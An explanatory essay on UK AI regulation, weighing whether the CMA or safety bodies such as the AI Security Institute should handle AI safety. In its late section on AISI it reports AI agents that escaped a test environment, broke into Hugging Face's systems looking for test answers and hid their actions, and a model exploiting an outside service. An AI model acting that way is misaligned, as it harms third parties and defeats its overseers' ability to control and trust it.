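# Should competition regulators deal with AI safety, or leave it to safety bodies?

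## What competition regulators and safety bodies do

Competition regulators are public bodies that police cartels, mergers and market power. Safety bodies are public bodies that mainly assess or limit the dangers of a technology. Both have work to do on the same artificial intelligence (AI) products, and governments have had to decide which problems each should handle.

Suppose a company launches an AI assistant. Its advertisements overstate what the assistant can do, so buyers do not get what they paid for. The assistant repeats one customer's private details to another. The company trained it on newspapers and novels without asking the publishers. A criminal uses it to write code for breaking into a hospital's network. The company also owns the operating system on which most people would use an assistant, so rival assistants struggle to find customers.

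In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the main competition and consumer protection regulator, deals with the advertisements and the operating system. The Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law, handles the leak. Publishers can take the copyright complaint to court. Police can pursue the criminal behind the hospital attack, but no British regulator has a clear duty to make sure that an AI model is hard to misuse. Should the CMA take on part of that job, since it is already dealing with the company, or leave it to safety specialists?

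### The competition regulator's job

A competition regulator looks at who sells in a market, who else could sell, and whether customers can switch. The CMA says its remit covers mergers that could restrict competition, anti-competitive agreements between firms, abuses of dominance, and whole markets where there may be competition or consumer problems. A cartel is an agreement between rivals not to compete, for instance by fixing prices or sharing out customers, and in Britain the individuals behind one can face criminal charges. A firm can legally be dominant, but it can't legally use its dominance to shut out rivals.

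When the CMA reviews a merger, it looks ahead to whether the deal may bring "a substantial lessening of competition", in the words of the Northern Irish Utility Regulator's *CMA* page. If so, it can block the deal or attach conditions. The CMA starts with a phase 1 investigation and can move a case to a more in-depth phase 2, where independent panel members decide.

Competition regulators can examine a whole market without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did in its 2023 review of foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. After a full market investigation, the CMA can impose binding remedies or change the structure of the market, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. It can also write tailored rules of conduct for certain large technology companies.

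Competition regulators don't need to ask whether a product is dangerous to do this work. If four firms competed fiercely to sell a model that helps people make poison, the regulator would have no grounds to object under competition law. Yet it might spend years investigating a monopolist whose model is harmless.

Consumer law brings competition regulators closer to questions of safety. Many countries, including Britain and the United States, have one agency enforce both competition and consumer law, with good reason. Competition protects buyers only if they can tell a good product from a bad one. Where sellers can lie about quality, honest firms lose customers to dishonest ones, and more competition may just produce more lying. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, has looked at competition authorities with extra functions such as consumer protection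 and sector regulation, and concluded that these combinations offer "both challenges and opportunities".

### Safety bodies, and two meanings of "safety"

Safety bodies start by asking what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what might prevent it. They ask the same questions whether a market has one firm or many. Some have strong powers, such as Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, which can keep an unsafe medical device off the market. Others, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can only test and advise. The UK founded AISI in 2023 to test frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that AISI "is not a regulator".

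People who disagree about whether a competition regulator should handle "AI safety" often mean different things by the term. Two meanings appear in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or formal statement of ministers' plans. Under the heading of safety, it describes an imaginary assistant that finds a dangerous activity on the internet and recommends it without explaining the context. The user tries it and gets hurt. A later box on risk assessment covers "high impact but low probability" risks, giving as examples biosecurity and existential risks from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's.

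Consumer harms are those that hurt a product's users, such as bad advice from an AI assistant, misleading claims and lost money. Severe AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm, either from misuse, such as weapons or cyber-attacks, or from AI systems acting against human intentions. It includes biosecurity and existential risks.

The harms differ in who suffers them as well as in size. When a product harms its own customers, they can complain, sue or switch to a rival. But a customer who wants help with a pathogen and gets it has no reason to complain, and the people harmed by this misuse never chose the product. Competition regulators exist to strengthen market pressure, which does little to protect these victims. When a system acts against human intentions, there may be no customer involved. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported recent incidents in which AI agents,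 systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

Some cases could reasonably fall to either a consumer regulator or a safety body. For example, a defect in one foundation model can quickly affect every product that other firms have built on it, as the UK government pointed out, so an ordinary fault could hurt many users at once.

### The white paper of March 2023

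The UK government presented the white paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It set out five principles for AI across the economy. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable, and they should treat people fairly. Organisations should be suitably open about how they use AI and how it reaches decisions, and somebody should be accountable for the results. People should also be able to challenge a harmful decision. Existing regulators would apply the principles within their remits, meaning the duties and powers that the law gives them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) named the CMA as one of these regulators, along with the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Health and Safety Executive.

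The UK government wrote in its safety principle that AI systems should function "in a robust, secure and safe way" throughout their life cycle, with continual attention to the risks. Ministers expected safety to be a core concern for some regulators and a marginal one for others, but they wanted all regulators to assess whether AI could pose a safety risk in their own domain. Read literally, that included the CMA. The safety principle does not mention competition law, which comes up under the fairness principle, where ministers wrote that AI should not "create unfair market outcomes".

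The government planned to create no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legal duty. Ministers expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if the voluntary approach worked. The duty would have been light in any case, because a regulator that showed it had taken account of each principle could still have decided that its sector needed no action.

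The UK government argued that regulators who already know a field are best placed to judge the risk of AI there, because the same technology can sort customer queries for an online clothes shop or help to diagnose patients. It said a new cross-sector regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably clash with the existing ones. It also argued that early legislation might burden companies and slow its own response as the technology changed. Patrick Vallance had warned against rushing in a review of regulation and innovation. Ministers also wanted regulators to consider the benefits lost by not using AI, in medicine for example.

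The argument that risk depends on context is convincing for consumer harm, because bad advice about chest pain is more dangerous than bad advice about trousers. It is less convincing for severe AI risk, because if a model can help an attacker, the attacker can use it whatever sector the developer intended it for.

The UK government conceded that some AI risks arise "across, or in the gaps between, existing regulatory remits". It wrote that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". Ministers still thought it premature to take specific regulatory action on foundation models, and instead proposed central functions inside government. Officials would keep a register of AI risks, watch for new ones and, where a priority risk fell outside every remit, suggest a remedy such as changing a regulator's remit. Ministers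 left the balance between AI developers and copyright owners to separate work on intellectual property, outside the framework.

They also saw the opposite danger, that some regulators might "begin to dominate" and fill gaps by reading their own remits too broadly, which would leave companies less sure of the rules.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, made this objection most forcefully. Its report *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) described the plan as resting on a "diffuse" network of regulators and laws. It argued that large parts of the economy had no regulator or only partial regulation, so nobody could tell who would apply the principles there. The areas it listed, as quoted in Global Relay's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*, included recruitment, education, policing, benefits administration, tax fraud detection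 and retail.

A job applicant whom software rejects unfairly may find that recruitment has no regulator of its own. Parliament could fix that by making a regulator responsible for the sector. The gap that ministers had admitted for language models is different, because a foundation model belongs to no sector. Even if every sector had a regulator, the company that trains the model may still answer to none of them for what the model can do.

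### The argument in 2026

The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the framework's reliance on existing regulators. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended this approach to a parliamentary committee, arguing that government regulates better when it can name the particular risks and harms that worry people (UK Parliament). Lord Harper, a member of the Conservative government that wrote the framework, said in a Lords debate in June 2026 that existing regulators should adopt its principles and that there should be no single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

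In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, MPs and peers repeated the old objection that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. They called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. That month a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" the existing framework will always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). But in its formal reply to the committee on 20 November, the government stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that agreement on common international principles should come before further national legislation. As of early December the government had set no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises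 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Three answers and four tests

Broadly, a government can divide the work in three ways.

One option is strict separation. The competition regulator enforces competition law, and consumer law where it has that job, and leaves the technology's dangers to a safety body. CMA officials would pursue the imaginary assistant's advertisements and its tie to the operating system. They would not consider the hospital attack, even if a remedy they were drafting made such attacks easier. Supporters like the clear lines of responsibility, and companies know whose rules apply. Critics worry about side effects like that one, and about risks that no safety body has the power to act on.

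A government could instead give the competition regulator a broad remit, so that officials consider safety when they judge a merger, design a remedy or decide which consumer cases to bring. The advantage is that the regulator already has powers and already deals with the relevant companies, since relatively few organisations develop foundation models. However, regulators might stretch their remits, and companies might learn to use safety as an excuse for keeping rivals out.

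The remaining option is to keep separate remits but require each body to consult the other, share evidence or give warning before it acts. The OECD found that arrangements among competition and consumer authorities range from informal contact to written memoranda to explicit provisions in law. The International Competition Network, a worldwide group of competition authorities, examined joint work outside enforcement in its *AWG Cooperation between Competition Authorities and Sector Regulators Report* (2025), which also counts privacy authorities as partners.

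In Britain, the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority already coordinate their work on digital matters through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The UK government praised the forum in 2023 but noted that it was not designed to run the whole AI framework. Coordination can stop two regulators from contradicting each other, but it takes time, and it does not give them the power to make a company withdraw a model if neither already has it.

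The best division of work between competition regulators and safety bodies may well differ from one problem to the next. Four criteria help in deciding who should handle a given problem: legal power, expertise, access to information and incentives.

Legal power is the ability to make a company do or stop doing something, and a body with good intentions may still lack that power. In 2023, some regulators told the UK government that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider how the new principles applied.

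The government found gaps in AI expertise at many regulators, though not all, including in technical knowledge of how companies use AI. Even a well-staffed competition regulator may have the wrong specialists for AI safety, because working out whether a merger will raise prices takes different skills from working out whether a model can help somebody grow a pathogen.

The CMA can demand documents using what CMS calls "considerable information-gathering powers", but its officials may not know which ones matter for safety. AISI's officials do know, but they rely on companies to cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that this does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or that companies will disclose incidents.

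Incentives, meaning what officials are praised and blamed for, are the hardest of the four to observe. A competition regulator can take credit for lower prices and new entrants. The head of a safety body will be blamed for a disaster it failed to prevent, but very little for a useful product it delayed. Ministers can shift these incentives without changing the law. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* describes such a shift. In the white paper, the Conservatives expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI. In the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published almost two years later, the Labour government encouraged the same regulators to promote AI innovation in their sectors.

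## The CMA's 2023 review of foundation models and what it left out

On 4 May 2023, five weeks after ministers published the white paper, the CMA opened a review of foundation models with a launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). It wanted to understand how the market might develop, what that could mean for competition and consumers, and which principles should guide the market. The CMA planned to read existing research, send companies short requests for information, hold meetings and publish a report in early September. It told companies that it might use their evidence in enforcement, or pass it to another regulator where the law allowed.

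In their foreword to the review, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, and Marcus Bokkerink, its chair, wrote that AI had also raised issues of safety, security, privacy, copyright and human rights, but that other regulators and the government were considering those. The CMA would keep to the questions it was "mandated and best placed to address". It could show that it had a mandate by pointing to its own statutes, but whether it was best placed depended on whether any other available body would do the job better.

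### Three themes and seven exclusions

The first theme was competition among the companies that develop foundation models. The CMA would ask whether newcomers could get the data, computing power, staff and money they needed, and whether the economics of the technology favoured a few large firms.

The second theme was the effect of foundation models on other markets, such as search engines and office software. Suppose a search company now needs a good foundation model to compete, and its biggest rival controls the best ones. If the rival refuses to supply the company, weak competition in one market spreads to another.

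The third theme was consumer protection, especially false or misleading information. Under this theme, officials also planned to examine whether market practices and incentives were leading to "accurate and safe foundation models", consistent with businesses' obligations under consumer law. The CMA therefore kept the part of safety that concerns a company's dealings with its own customers.

The CMA then named seven subjects it did not propose to focus on, because other authorities or the government were "better placed" to address them.

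The CMA's list of exclusions began with artificial general intelligence and wider issues of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The CMA made an exception for any of these issues that came up under its consumer theme. It did not list the misuse of models for weapons or cyber-attacks, but Cardell and Bokkerink had already put safety and security outside the review. Together, the list and their earlier statement excluded almost all severe AI risk.

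The CMA also set aside the effect of foundation models on jobs, which no British regulator is responsible for.

The review left out compliance with the online safety bill, which Ofcom would enforce once Parliament had passed it. This exclusion covered harmful content and misinformation "unrelated to a transactional context". The review therefore covered a chatbot that misled people about a refund, but not one that misled them about an election.

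The CMA also excluded intellectual property. It would not ask whether developers had complied with copyright law, or whether publishers and other creators could stay in business. It also would not examine compliance with data protection law or harms to privacy, which were the ICO's job.

The remaining two exclusions concerned what developers need to build models. The CMA would not consider whether to invest more in cloud computing for academic research, and it would not study in detail how companies design, make and export advanced chips.

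The CMA had good reason to call other authorities "better placed" to handle some of these topics. The ICO had a statute to enforce and could fine companies, and ministers could decide how much to spend on research computing. The case was weaker for chips, since a competition regulator is an obvious body to study competition among chip suppliers. The CMA may have lacked the time in 2023, as it was planning a paper on AI chips within a year. It did not say which authority was better placed to handle artificial general intelligence and alignment.

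### Safety through "narrow lenses"

The CMA explained its view of safety soon afterwards in *The Competition and Markets Authority’s response to government’s White Paper, ‘AI regulation’*. On the principle of safety, security and robustness, it said that the harms it prevents are not the ones people usually mean by safety. Weak competition causes harm slowly, through higher costs and less innovation, and consumers can also suffer directly when a business infringes their rights. The CMA wrote that it looked at safety through these "narrow lenses" and not more broadly, as the Office for Product Safety and Standards might.

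The CMA's example was fake reviews. It had open consumer law cases against Amazon and Google, and one of its questions was whether the companies' AI systems for detecting fake reviews were robust against people trying to get round them. That is a reasonable reading of "robustness", but most people would expect something very different under a heading about AI safety.

The CMA also explained how competition could make products safer. In a market that works well, customers who find a product insecure or unreliable switch to a competitor, which gives companies a reason to test their systems properly. The CMA accepted that this can fail when consumers cannot judge the technology for themselves, and said it might then have to intervene.

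But this mechanism protects only a product's own customers, and the CMA did not discuss that limit under the safety principle. When the customer is the attacker, competition gives the developer no reason to turn them away and may give it a reason to keep them.

The CMA also wrote that regulators could not directly enforce the principles in the government's white paper unless Parliament placed new duties on companies. Without those duties, regulators could act only where an existing duty overlapped with a principle.

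### What the CMA found

The CMA published its findings on 18 September 2023. In the short version of its report, also called *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA said it had engaged with more than 70 organisations and individuals, including developers, businesses that used the models, consumer groups and academics. It looked at how companies develop models, how other markets use them and what consumers experience. For each, it sketched a good outcome and a worrying one, and warned that these were simplified pictures, not forecasts.

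The CMA concluded that a developer needs computing power, data, expertise and capital to enter the market, and that all four could become harder to get. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, tended to perform better but cost far more. The CMA cited estimates of $4 million for the computing used to train Meta's LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters, and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion. Most developers did not own enough computers to train a model, so they had to make a deal with a cloud provider. Some providers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also developed models, so a newcomer might depend on a rival for its computing power.

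Data could also become a barrier. Developers had trained many successful models on publicly available web data, but they might soon run out of it. Those who owned private data, or could afford to buy it, would then have an advantage. Text generated by other models was a possible substitute, but the CMA had heard that training on it could permanently damage a model's performance.

The CMA also found evidence that newcomers could still enter the market. A university team had built a model called Alpaca for $600 by starting from a leaked copy of LLaMA, and businesses told the CMA they could switch between suppliers fairly easily. The CMA counted around 160 foundation models worldwide, although companies were not using or selling all of them. It saw "vibrant competition" in the development of models and thought leaving such markets alone might be the best policy.

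In its discussion of early movers, the CMA suggested that a company active in other markets could use information from its customers there to improve its models. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright pointed out that this advantage comes from having the data and has little to do with entering the market first, so the CMA was partly repeating its earlier point about access to data. The criticism is technical, but it shows that the CMA still had plenty to work out within its own field. The CMA also ended this part of its analysis with five major uncertainties, including whether smaller models could catch up with large ones.

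On consumer harm, the CMA worried most about false information. Models "hallucinate", producing convincing but wrong answers, and people in the industry doubted that anyone would eliminate the problem. More than four million people in Britain had already used services based on these models, according to a survey by the consultancy Deloitte. The CMA also feared that models would make old frauds cheaper and more convincing, including fake reviews, scam emails and faked videos of real people. In one study it cited, people spotted faked images 42% to 77% of the time, though their stated confidence was 73% to 85%.

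When something goes wrong, a consumer might not know whom to blame, because one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third put it on a website. If none of them is held responsible for the harm, none has much reason to spend money on preventing it.

Some of the excluded subjects still came up here. The CMA reported a concern that models might manipulate their users, and wrote that "without measures to improve safety" they could conceivably behave deceptively. Deceptive behaviour is an alignment question, even if the CMA was thinking of shoppers. It also wanted safeguards against "bad actors", by which it mainly meant fraudsters. A developer might use the same safeguards against somebody planning a serious cyber-attack, so the line between consumer harm and severe AI risk was never very clear.

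*Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the CMA's press release of the same day, listed the seven principles it proposed for the market. Under these principles, developers and the businesses that use their models should be accountable for what consumers receive. Companies should have access to the inputs they need. The market should keep a diversity of business models, both open and closed. Businesses should have a choice of ways to use the models. They should also have the flexibility to switch between models or use several. Firms should deal fairly and not use their power in one market to shut out rivals in another. Users should get enough information about a model's risks and limits to make an informed choice.

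None of the seven principles in the CMA's 2023 review was a safety principle, though accountability and transparency come close. The principles weren't binding, so a company that ignored them would break the law only if it also broke competition or consumer law.

### From September 2023 to 2026

The CMA sounded more worried seven months later. "When we started this work, we were curious," Cardell said in April 2024, in remarks the CMA released to the press. "Now, we have real concerns."

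Those concerns were about market power. In its update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the CMA described three risks. Companies that control computing power, data or expertise might keep them from rivals. Powerful firms might use existing products, such as phones or search engines, to steer people towards particular AI services. And partnerships between large firms and developers might extend the large firms' power. It had found more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia. The CMA suspected that companies had designed some of these to avoid merger rules, and said it would step up its use of those rules.

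In *AI apocalypse or market domination* (2024), the law firm Lewis Silkin contrasted these worries with more dramatic ones and said that the CMA did not anticipate the end of humanity. The CMA had no view on that question because it had excluded it in May 2023, so its silence is not evidence that the risk is small.

By 2024 the CMA was taking part in the wider debate about safety rules from the standpoint of competition. It wrote that safety was "not directly" within its remit, but that it had an important role in making sure others understood the links between safety and competition. It mainly warned that rules might be so burdensome that only large firms could comply, which would protect those firms from new rivals. It supported a recommendation by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy.

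The warning is sensible and within the CMA's expertise. But the CMA was commenting on the drawbacks of safety rules after declining to study most of the harms those rules might prevent. In the same paper, though, the CMA wrote that rules that make models safer and more reliable can win consumers' trust, and that competition can push firms to improve safety. Both arguments work best for harms that customers notice.

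The CMA went furthest into safety practice in its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024). Under the heading of accountability, it urged companies to look for weaknesses in their models, for example through human review and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These are also standard tools for studying severe AI risk. The CMA did not require these checks or set a standard for how well they should be done.

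The CMA also settled its principles, cutting them to six by merging flexibility into choice. On 29 April 2024 the CMA (2024) published a strategic update on AI, as the government had asked it and other regulators to do. It called data protection, security, copyright and safety "parallel issues" and said it needed to stay connected with the regulators responsible for them, but again did not say who was responsible for safety.

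The CMA had promised a further update for autumn 2024. In December 2025, the timetable on the case page for its review, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), still ended with the technical report of April 2024. By then the CMA was building its AI work into everything else it did, and said only that it might publish further updates from time to time. It still stood by its principles. It was monitoring AI markets for their effects on consumers, competition, investment, productivity and growth, but did not list safety.

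At the start of 2026, the CMA was monitoring AI markets, asking companies to follow six voluntary principles and relying on its ordinary powers when it found a breach of the law. Those powers have grown because the digital markets bill, which it mentioned repeatedly in 2023, became law in May 2024. The line it draws between its own work and AI safety has hardly changed since the review's launch document.

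### The case for a narrow review

The CMA's best argument for this boundary is legal. Parliament gave it duties on competition and consumer protection, and a public body can do only what the law allows. If the CMA had ordered a company to delay a model because it might help somebody make a weapon, the company could have challenged the order in court and would probably have won. This argument is weaker against studying the subject. The review produced a report and some voluntary principles, and a few pages on severe AI risk would have been much harder to challenge than an order. But companies might reasonably have wondered why a regulator was asking for evidence on something it could not regulate.

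Will Hayter (2023), senior director of the CMA's Digital Markets Unit, told the Lords committee in October 2023 that the CMA also had nobody who specialised full-time in AI governance. It employed nine data scientists, with funding approved for five more, as well as three data engineers and 20 technologists who did broader research and advice. Between 15 and 20 people had worked on the foundation model review, equivalent to about ten full-time staff for four months, with help from a panel of nine outside experts.

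The CMA had not audited any large language models in the previous five years. It had completed about ten investigations of other large systems that Hayter considered comparable, and he thought it was well placed to audit algorithms in general. But that experience would have been little help in testing a model for severe AI risk.

The CMA had trouble hiring and keeping AI specialists because private firms wanted them too, but even with more of them it would have struggled to examine the models. Hayter wrote that in competition and consumer cases it could not make a company enter particular prompts into its AI system and hand over the answers. Companies also did not always describe their training data in enough detail. The digital markets bill would let the CMA test systems at the largest firms, but only those it had formally designated and only under the new regime. Even then, Hayter expected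 officials would mostly review a firm's own plans for checking its language models.

Staffing had improved by April 2024, when the CMA had more than 80 people in its data and technology unit and about 70 in the Digital Markets Unit, and planned to have around 200 working on the new regime. The data and technology unit's total includes behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists, so comparing it with the earlier figure of nine data scientists would overstate the growth in the CMA's AI expertise. Most of the planned growth was for digital markets work, which Parliament was about to assign to the CMA.

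The staffing figures show why the CMA could not have taken on AI safety in 2023, but not who should be responsible for it in the long run. A regulator without a safety mandate has no reason to hire safety experts. Parliament could have given the CMA both the mandate and the money, but it would then have had to justify building a second team of scarce specialists when the government was already setting one up elsewhere.

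The narrow scope also gave the CMA a question it could answer, and it published its report about four and a half months after launching the review. If it had tried to settle whether advanced AI might escape human control, it would probably have finished much later, with a weaker report on competition. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks, so a late report would have been much less useful.

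### What the narrow review could miss

The CMA's fast answer is useful only if it holds up without the question it left out, and some of its conclusions may depend on how dangerous the models are. For example, the CMA warned against burdensome rules and wanted regulation to be proportionate and aimed at identified risks. Suppose a rule made every developer of frontier AI spend £20 million on testing before each release. If the models can do little harm, the rule mainly protects rich companies from poorer competitors. If one release in fifty might help somebody cause a disaster, £20 million is a small expense compared with the potential damage. The effect on competition is the same in both cases, so judging whether the rule is proportionate requires a view on the danger.

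The CMA's belief that competition encourages safety raises a similar problem. A developer that fears losing customers will work to reduce wrong answers, because customers dislike them. The same fear could lead it to cut short its tests for dangerous capabilities, because those tests delay the launch and few customers would know. More competition might then reduce consumer harm while increasing severe AI risk. The CMA also wanted a range of frontier models, including open ones, and it acknowledged in a single sentence that unrestricted use of open models could raise safety concerns.

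The CMA excluded copyright and data protection questions in May 2023, but, as it later recognised, its account of barriers to entry also depended partly on the answers. In 2024 it reported doubts among the people it consulted about whether developers could lawfully keep training models on material from the web. If courts or regulators restricted the practice, companies with their own data would gain, and early movers might keep an advantage that later entrants could not copy.

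The CMA could have stated its assumptions about safety without investigating alignment itself. For example, it might have said that it favoured many competing frontier developers on the assumption that none of their models could cause large-scale harm, and that it would reconsider if a safety body found otherwise. The CMA did say that competition alone was not enough and that policy should take account of safety, data protection and intellectual property, but it did not say which of its conclusions would change if the models turned out to be dangerous. This omission mattered little while the principles were voluntary, but it would matter much more if the CMA used the same reasoning to force a company to share a model or the means to build one.

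Businesses have complained about a different consequence of dividing the work: nobody tells them what to do when two sets of rules conflict. The clearest statement of this complaint is in Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025). Open Loop is a programme backed by Meta that brings companies together to try out policy ideas, and a Meta public policy director wrote the study's foreword. The study includes a request to clarify where the CMA's competition principles conflict with other rules, especially on data protection. These could conflict, for instance, because the CMA wants customers to be able to take their data to a rival service, but a customer's chat history may contain private details about other people.

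Meta's complaint is probably fair, though the company has an interest in the subject. It develops foundation models and was among the large firms whose growing role worried the CMA, so it may hope that "clarity" will mean fewer obligations. When the CMA asked for comments on its draft principles, it found strong support for having them, but some people wanted to know how they would work in practice and how they related to the work of other regulators. Meta may have been among the companies consulted, so this isn't fully independent support for its complaint. The CMA took the problem seriously enough to plan a joint statement with the ICO on competition, consumer protection and data protection in foundation models, which it could do because the ICO already existed as the data protection regulator.

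The CMA had no such partner for severe AI risk. Its launch document correctly said that other regulators and the government were considering safety, but considering a risk does not give them the power to reduce it. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *UK CMA publishes initial report on regulation of AI* (2023), linked the review to the government's decision to rely on existing regulators. Under that approach, each regulator can stay within its remit and treat severe risk as the others' responsibility, which leaves open the gap that ministers had admitted in the white paper.

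Nobody had the legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Only Parliament could create that power, but the CMA could have pointed out the gap. It had said at the launch that the review might lead to recommendations to the government and other regulators, and it knew from its own work on the white paper how little regulators could enforce. In the short version of the September report, however, the CMA did not mention the gap and asked only that different areas of policy develop "in a joined-up way".

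In May 2023, the closest thing to a responsible body was a new taskforce on foundation models, which the CMA mentioned in its account of the government's plans. The taskforce had £100 million in start-up funding and was asked to build up Britain's own capability in the technology. It had no regulatory powers, and the government turned it into AISI before the end of the year.

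## The AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), called it the world's first state-sponsored organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. The institute's main job is to test new kinds of model, before and after release, for capabilities that could cause harm. It therefore took on much of the severe AI risk that the CMA had set aside six months earlier, but Parliament gave it no legal powers for this work.

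In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that it also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. The institute still covered the risk of losing control of AI, although its new name suggested a move towards crime and national security. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

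The government also announced that it would explore using Claude, an AI model from the American developer Anthropic, in public services. It hoped to make similar agreements with other leading AI companies, so ministers were seeking to work with the same companies whose models AISI was testing.

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that AISI would move to a new unit at the centre of government, while the business department would handle frontier technologies and the culture department would oversee Ofcom. Ball found it unclear how much of this the AI minister would control day to day. AISI now has a more direct route to the prime minister, but the business department is responsible for the technology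 it tests.

AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper ranked AISI among the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind.

### How AISI tests a model

No law requires a company to let AISI see a new model before launch, so the company decides whether to do so. If it agrees, it gives AISI's testers access before the launch.

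The testers try to find the most the model can do. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product may measure the filters more than the model. In cyber tests described in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, AISI gave models access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect requests for help with hacking. The results are a better guide to what an attacker might achieve after getting past the filters than to what an ordinary customer could do.

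AISI also examines the safeguards and suggests improvements. Its testers tell the company about any problems they find. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," an AISI computer scientist called Davies told The Star.

An early example was the testing of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. AISI and its American counterpart ran separate but complementary tests of the model's biological, cyber and software capabilities and its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the launch and reported them publicly in November, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Only the American results were published for the biological tests. There are good reasons to withhold some information about a model's biological capabilities, but doing so leaves outsiders with less evidence for judging whether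 the company responded well.

Besides permission to test a model, AISI needs the company to provide it early enough for proper testing, and may need a version without the usual filters. It also needs to know if the company changes the model after the tests. A company could formally cooperate and still make the work much less useful, for example by giving the testers three days when they need three weeks.

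After the tests, the company decides whether to launch. Suppose AISI finds that one attempt in 20 gets past a safeguard against bioweapons requests, and the company considers that acceptable. AISI can argue with the company and warn ministers, but it can't delay the launch. The law also sets no maximum failure rate that would settle the disagreement.

### What the tests have found

In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. The Star reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that AISI finds problems the companies have missed or not fixed, but weaker evidence that the arrangement makes models safe, since the testers were still finding major gaps after more than two years of reporting them.

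AISI's clearest influence on policy so far came in spring 2026. It found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable of cyber-attacks than any model it had tested before (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). Ministers then warned businesses directly. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that new models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems.

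That warning was useful because a company that knows about a threat can repair its systems. The government could use AISI's findings to help potential victims prepare, but it had no frontier AI law that let it set conditions for the model itself.

A few months later, several incidents revealed a different limit. During an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to eWeek, and took steps to hide what they had done, according to Rough. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after a testing firm misconfigured the test environment.

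These models did their damage during testing. A law that only required companies to let AISI test models before release might not have prevented either incident, because the danger began before the companies were ready to sell them. The government responded to the summer's incidents by announcing a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. That may limit the damage next time, but it doesn't give AISI a right to inspect how companies contain their unreleased models.

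### When a company keeps a model back

Companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to give AISI access to models before release. By 2024 Politico was reporting that AISI could not get access to some of them, and the Commons science committee was worried, according to Computer Weekly. The agreement was voluntary, so publicity was about the only penalty for breaking it. The committee's report, announced in Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

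The problem returned on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. The Financial Times first reported this, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* added that the model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners. American testing organisations were given access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that people familiar with the matter had described concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

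TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the FT's claim that this was the first major model a company had withheld from AISI before launch. That seems to conflict with the reports from 2024, unless the earlier models don't count as major. Anthropic had not explained its decision, so outsiders could not tell whether it disliked AISI's tests, wanted to launch quickly or was under pressure from Washington.

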